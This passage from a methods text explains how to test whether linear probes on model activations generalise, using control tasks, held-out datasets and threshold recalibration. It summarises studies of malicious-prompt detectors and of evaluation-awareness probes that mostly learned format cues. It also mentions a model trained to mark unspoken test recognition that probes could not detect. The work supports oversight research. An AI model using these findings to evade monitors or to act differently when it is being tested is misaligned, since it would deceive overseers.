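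On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A word's random tag never changes, whereas its real tag can depend on the sentence, and the embeddings don't reflect the sentence. Yet the real tags take little more than half as many bits to encode as the random ones. Real tags follow patterns, so the probe can guess the tag of a new word from similar words, but it has to learn every random tag separately.

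Description length also separated trained from untrained layers more clearly than accuracy did. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's embeddings and replaced the layers above with random matrices. A part-of-speech probe then scored 95.7%, about 2 points below its score on the trained first layer, but encoding the labels took 294,000 bits, compared with 192,000 for the trained layer. When the task was labeling whole phrases, encoding the labels took 1,149,000 bits with the embeddings alone, 68,000 fewer with the random layer, and 579,000 fewer with the trained one.

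The result of this method still depends on the probe. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes, the length of the online code depends on the learning algorithm. It also depends on the size of the dataset and the order of the examples, so only lengths from the same procedure are comparable. With few examples and thousands of activations, a weak regularization penalty can also lengthen the code, since a true label given a probability of 0.001 takes about 10 bits. And a code may be short because the wording of the texts reveals the labels, so text-only baselines are still necessary.

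Researchers can combine this method with a control task. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a forecasting model, compares the probe's code length with that of a code that treats all classes as equally likely. The probe's code must be shorter for the real labels but no shorter for the control labels.

### Controls for positions in a sequence

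A probe can memorise more than word types. When the examples are steps in a sequence, it may learn which labels are common at each position. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted control tasks to this case. They had two language models reason step by step, then copied the activations from each token of the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the model then answered correctly, and trained a linear probe to predict this label.

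Earlier tokens recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting a token's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls. The first gives each position a random label that stays the same across all questions, which the probe can learn only by recognising positions, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes had to recognise words. The second shuffles the real labels among tokens at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomises which questions succeed there. The table shows ROC-AUC averaged over 25 tasks.

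| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The first control shows that the probes can partly recognise positions. The second shows that the real success rates of those positions can raise a score only about 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, so position explains little of the real score. But a probe could still score higher by recognising easy questions, where more of the tokens recover the answer, and neither control would reveal this.

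For the small networks that track brackets and other sequences, Jiang gave each sequence the full list of labels from another sequence. This preserves how common each label is at each position and how labels follow one another. For bracket depth, which has 11 classes, the control probes scored about 24%, while the real probes reached 100%. Position alone would also give about 24%, and a uniform guess would give 9%. Like shuffling labels across whole texts, this control gives a baseline score but doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise.

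Another of Jiang's experiments tests more directly whether the probe could have learned the task. Jiang trained some networks to report the type of the most recent bracket still open, and others, on the same sequences, to report only how deeply nested the brackets were. The same kind of linear probe then had to predict the bracket type from each network, on test cases where neither the bracket counts nor the last four tokens helped predict it. At the third of four layers, the probe was 96% accurate on transformers trained to report the type and 54% on those trained to report the depth, where chance is 50%. A probe that could work out the bracket type by itself should have succeeded on both.

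## Does a cross-validated score hold on data from another source?

A probe can learn a cue that predicts the label throughout a dataset, like the horror-film vocabulary in the film-forum example. Cross-validation within that dataset can't expose the cue, because the cue works equally well in every fold. Shuffling the labels can't expose it either, because the cue does predict the real labels in that dataset.

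If a cue matches a yes-or-no label in 95% of a dataset's examples, a probe that follows the cue will be about 95% accurate in every fold. You can't tell from that dataset how often the cue will match the label in data from another source. If it matches only 50% or 20% of the time, the probe's accuracy will fall to that figure.

### Holding out a whole source

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation requires several datasets with the same target. For each dataset Dᵢ, the researcher trains a probe f₋ᵢ on all the others and computes

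scoreᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where M is a measure such as accuracy. This is grouped cross-validation with whole datasets as the groups. Researchers can also hold out one topic, language or format at a time, which helps to identify the cue. If a fear probe fails only when the test texts are in a new format, such as emails, it probably relied on format.

If there are only two or three sources, the researcher can train a classifier on each one and test it on each of the others. The researcher must not use the held-out source to choose the layer or settings, and must remove any text that occurs in more than one source from all but one of them.

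In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied leave-one-dataset-out evaluation to probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation but 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four models, the gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

Another classifier, trained on the same activations, correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. Knowing the dataset is often enough to infer the label, because 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. The probe also did worse on a dataset that was half malicious and half harmless when it hadn't trained on other prompts from that dataset. Its accuracy on the dataset's official test set was 69.1%, compared with 94.5% when it had.

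The 0.912 is calculated from pooled predictions, with a different probe for each held-out dataset. Part of the drop may therefore come from differences in the scale of the probes' scores, as with pooling over ordinary folds.

### The spread across 29 datasets

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) ran the same kind of test with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. A linear probe's ROC-AUC averaged 0.814 on the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, compared with 0.998 in five-fold cross-validation over the whole collection.

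The other 22 datasets each have only one class, so ROC-AUC is undefined for them. David and colleagues instead report accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, which is the share of prompts flagged in a malicious dataset or not flagged in a harmless one. The table shows five of the datasets. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Linear probe | Attention probe |
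|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | attacks planted in tool results | 100.0% | 56.1% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 43.0% | 64.2% |
| Alpaca | harmless instructions | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| xLAM | harmless tool use | 7.3% | 99.5% |
| APIGen-MT | harmless tool use over several turns | 0.4% | 2.8% |

The linear probe flagged almost all the harmless prompts in the last two rows. In both cases, most of the tool-use prompts left for training were attacks, so the probe may have learned to associate the tool-use format with attacks.

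The standard deviation of accuracy across the 29 datasets was between 0.25 and 0.30, depending on the type of probe. David and colleagues contrast this with 0.01 under five-fold cross-validation. The 0.01 appears to be in percentage points of ROC-AUC (99.80% ± 0.01%), so the two figures aren't in the same units. Even so, scores varied much more across datasets than across ordinary folds. Each ordinary fold had about 33,700 test prompts from the same mix of datasets, so the folds differed only by chance.

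The linear probe classified 77.5% of all the held-out prompts correctly. This average is a poor predictor of its accuracy on a thirtieth dataset, because its accuracy was above 90% on 15 datasets and below 50% on five.

### Five levels of language proficiency

The same problem occurs with more than two classes. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict a language learner's proficiency from an essay, using five levels from beginner to advanced. The 6,049 essays came from nine collections in seven languages.

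Their main measure, quadratic weighted kappa, takes the order of the levels into account:

κ = 1 − (Σ (i − j)² O_ij) / (Σ (i − j)² E_ij)

Here O_ij is the number of essays at true level i that the probe assigns to level j, and E_ij is the number expected if the probe kept its total for each level but chose the essays at random. A mistake of two levels counts four times as much as a mistake of one. A perfect probe scores 1, and random assignment scores 0 on average.

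For comparison, they trained a baseline using only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

| | Test essays from the same collections | Test essays from a held-out collection |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, average over all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Weighted kappa, baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Macro F1, probe with the best score in the first column | 0.602 | 0.311 |
| Macro F1, baseline | 0.347 | 0.257 |

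The probes' average advantage over the baseline, measured in weighted kappa, shrinks from 0.141 to 0.043 on held-out collections. One likely reason is that each collection has its own mix of levels. About 96% of the Italian essays are at the second or third level, while 76% of the essays in one English collection are at the top two. A probe that detects which collection an essay comes from can therefore predict its level fairly well without measuring the quality of the writing.

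Macro F1 may exaggerate the drop, because four of the nine collections have no essays at one of the levels, and a missing class can lower macro F1 even if the probe is no worse. The cause of the failure is also hard to identify. Only English and Portuguese appear in more than one collection, so holding out a collection usually means holding out its language, essay topics and grading method together.

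### Tests that look like tests

A researcher who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular cue can build a dataset in which the cue and the target vary independently. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Such probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from real user requests, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, such as four lettered options.

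Devbunova therefore added two more kinds of prompt. The first kind was user requests that a language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The second was test prompts in a casual format, taken from the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning. The table shows how often two probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified each kind of prompt as a test.

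| Prompts | Correct answer | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests | ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | test | 0.0% | 100.0% |

With the usual training, the probe is almost perfect on the first two rows and almost always wrong on the last two. It evidently learned to recognise the format. Prompt length can't explain the result, since Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user requests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without a benchmark format, had almost no effect.

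Paired training uses all four kinds of prompt, so format no longer predicts the label. It fixes both failures on other prompts from the same four sources. But when Devbunova tried the probe on AdvBench and HarmBench, two outside collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test models, it classified none of the prompts as tests. The 100% on MuTual is also suspicious, because an opening line of dialogue hardly reveals that it comes from a test. The probe may be detecting features specific to MuTual. Trying it on conversational test prompts from a source outside its training data would help to check this.

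### The wording of the contrast

The prompts that define a probe's direction are also a kind of source. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and put each around the same task text. Each of the 36 pairs gave a direction for each of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Noël then computed the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size.

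When the same announcement of a test was paired with three different descriptions of ordinary use, the correlations between model size and measured test awareness were −0.82, −0.02 and +0.94. Anyone who used only one of these descriptions could have concluded that larger models are less aware of being tested, equally aware, or more aware. Of all 36 combinations, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

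Noise in the test items doesn't explain these results, although noise can easily distort a correlation over four models. When Noël split the items in half, the trends for the 36 combinations were similar in both halves (a reliability of 0.874). The directions were also stable as long as the wording stayed the same. Two directions from the same wording but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), compared with only 0.37 for different wordings.

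Resampling the items, as cross-validation does, would therefore make these directions look extremely reliable. Noël estimates that differences between models account for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, could rise to 0.541 with unlimited wordings, but only to 0.021 with unlimited items.

### A probe that did transfer

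Some probes still perform well on other datasets. Bhandari and colleagues trained their best probes for correct answers, which were small neural networks, only on TriviaQA, then tested them on two other question collections, HaluEval and PopQA. The table shows ROC-AUC.

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
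| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

ROC-AUC on HaluEval was about as high as on TriviaQA for Gemma and Llama. Transfer to PopQA, whose questions are about obscure people and things, was weaker for Gemma and Qwen.

Their labelling method may have helped. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Each answer is equally likely to be followed by either word, so an answer's length or style alone doesn't reveal the label. To do well, the probe has to combine the added word with information about whether the answer is correct.

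An ordinary probe for Gemma, trained directly on correct and incorrect answers, scored slightly higher on TriviaQA (0.769), but its score fell to 0.654 on HaluEval and 0.541 on PopQA. Someone choosing between the two probes by their TriviaQA scores would have picked the one that transfers worse. The probes also use activations from different tokens, so the difference in labels may not explain the whole gap.

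### When the ranking survives but the threshold doesn't

A shift to a new source can ruin a probe's decisions without affecting its ranking of the texts. Suppose emails have activations that differ from those of forum posts by a constant vector d. The probe's sum for each text then becomes

w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d

Every sum changes by the same amount, w·d, so the order of the texts and the ROC-AUC stay the same. But many texts may cross the threshold.

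Suppose a fear probe's sums follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.5 for fear texts and −1.5 for other texts. The threshold is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and the two classes are equally common.

| Change in every sum | ROC-AUC | Recall | False positive rate | F1 for fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.98 | 93% | 7% | 0.93 |
| −3 | 0.98 | 7% | 0% | 0.13 |
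| +3 | 0.98 | 100% | 93% | 0.68 |

Real shifts usually worsen the ranking a little as well. The table gives results from Mishra and colleagues for their probe of medical answers in Gemma-3-4B. They trained the probe on textbook prose. The threshold is either 0.5 or the value at which recall exceeds the false positive rate by the most.

| Style | ROC-AUC | F1 at 0.5 | Best threshold | F1 at best threshold |
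|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.768 | 0.684 | 0.79 | 0.663 |
| Patient | 0.736 | 0.704 | 0.67 | 0.708 |
| Colloquial | 0.701 | 0.462 | 0.00 | 0.709 |
| Clinical note | 0.613 | 0.191 | 0.00 | 0.605 |

When the text changes from textbook prose to colloquial language, ROC-AUC falls by 0.067 and F1 by 0.222. Choosing a new threshold brings F1 back up to 0.709, so most of the drop in F1 came from the old threshold. For Llama-3-8B, the best thresholds for the four styles, in the same order, were 0.64, 0.97, 0.04 and 1.00.

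These figures overstate how easy the repair is, because Mishra and colleagues chose the best thresholds on the test texts. They also chose the layer separately for each style, so the thresholds may differ partly because they come from different probes.

F1 can also change when only the base rate differs between sources. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a method that seemed to improve F1 by 0.089 on diabetes data in which positive cases were more common than in training. The method did not improve ROC-AUC, and its F1 advantage disappeared when the baseline's threshold was also chosen on the training source.

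A detector's main risk on a new source is often a jump in false positives. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on tidy collections of harmless instructions may give a very different false positive rate on real chatbot traffic. The threshold can be reset using only harmless texts from the new source. For example, a threshold that flags the ten highest-scoring of 200 such texts should give a false positive rate of about 5%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Measuring recall or F1 on the new source still requires labelled positives.

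### Why a probe fails to transfer

If the ranking fails too, there are three main explanations. The network may not represent the target in the new texts, the probe may have learned the wrong direction, or the labels may mean something different in the new source.

The first check is to train a new probe on the new source and cross-validate it there. If it scores near chance despite plenty of examples, the layer probably doesn't contain the information in a form this kind of probe can use. If it does well, the new activations contain something that predicts the labels, though this could be another cue specific to that source.

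Fitting the probe differently on data from the original source may also improve its score on another source. When Mishra and colleagues replaced logistic regression with the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect answers, ROC-AUC on clinical notes rose by 0.070 on average. Training on a mixture of all four styles raised it by more than 0.12 in two of the four models. The activations therefore contained more information about correctness than the original probe used.

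Their largest drop is harder to explain. Probes trained on questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical exams, scored 0.776 on average on other MedQA questions but 0.561 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA, without changing the answers, left the score at 0.559. But the score rose to 0.727 when the language model that had written the training texts rewrote the answers as well as the questions.

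The wording of the answers therefore seems to matter more than the medical facts. Part of the recovery may come from answer length, because that language model tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. Word count alone had a ROC-AUC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten texts, but only 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers. This is a good reason to run text-only baselines on the new source too.

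Removing the cues that identify a dataset doesn't reliably improve accuracy on new datasets. Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best predicted which dataset a prompt came from. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points overall, but it rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. The directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that identify attacks.

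A researcher can check whether the labels mean the same thing by having the same people relabel a sample from each source by the same rules. In the language-learning study, one collection's labels were the average of three raters' scores, another's came from judges comparing essays in pairs, and a third's were based on the level of the student's course. A probe could measure proficiency correctly and still disagree with some of these labels. PopQA has a similar problem, because model responses were often requests to clarify which person or thing a question meant, and the automatic grading marked these as wrong.

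The label may also describe the data's source even though the researcher wants to know about the model. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a special symbol to its answers when it recognised a test, and none of ten linear probes reliably predicted that symbol (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*).

If the labels do match, the researcher can train one probe on both sources. A good score on both is some evidence that the network represents the target in the same way in each, but with thousands of dimensions, the probe can also score well by adding together two unrelated directions, one useful for forum posts and the other for emails. Testing the probe on a third source, such as diary entries, is a better check, because neither direction is likely to work there unless it captures something the sources share.
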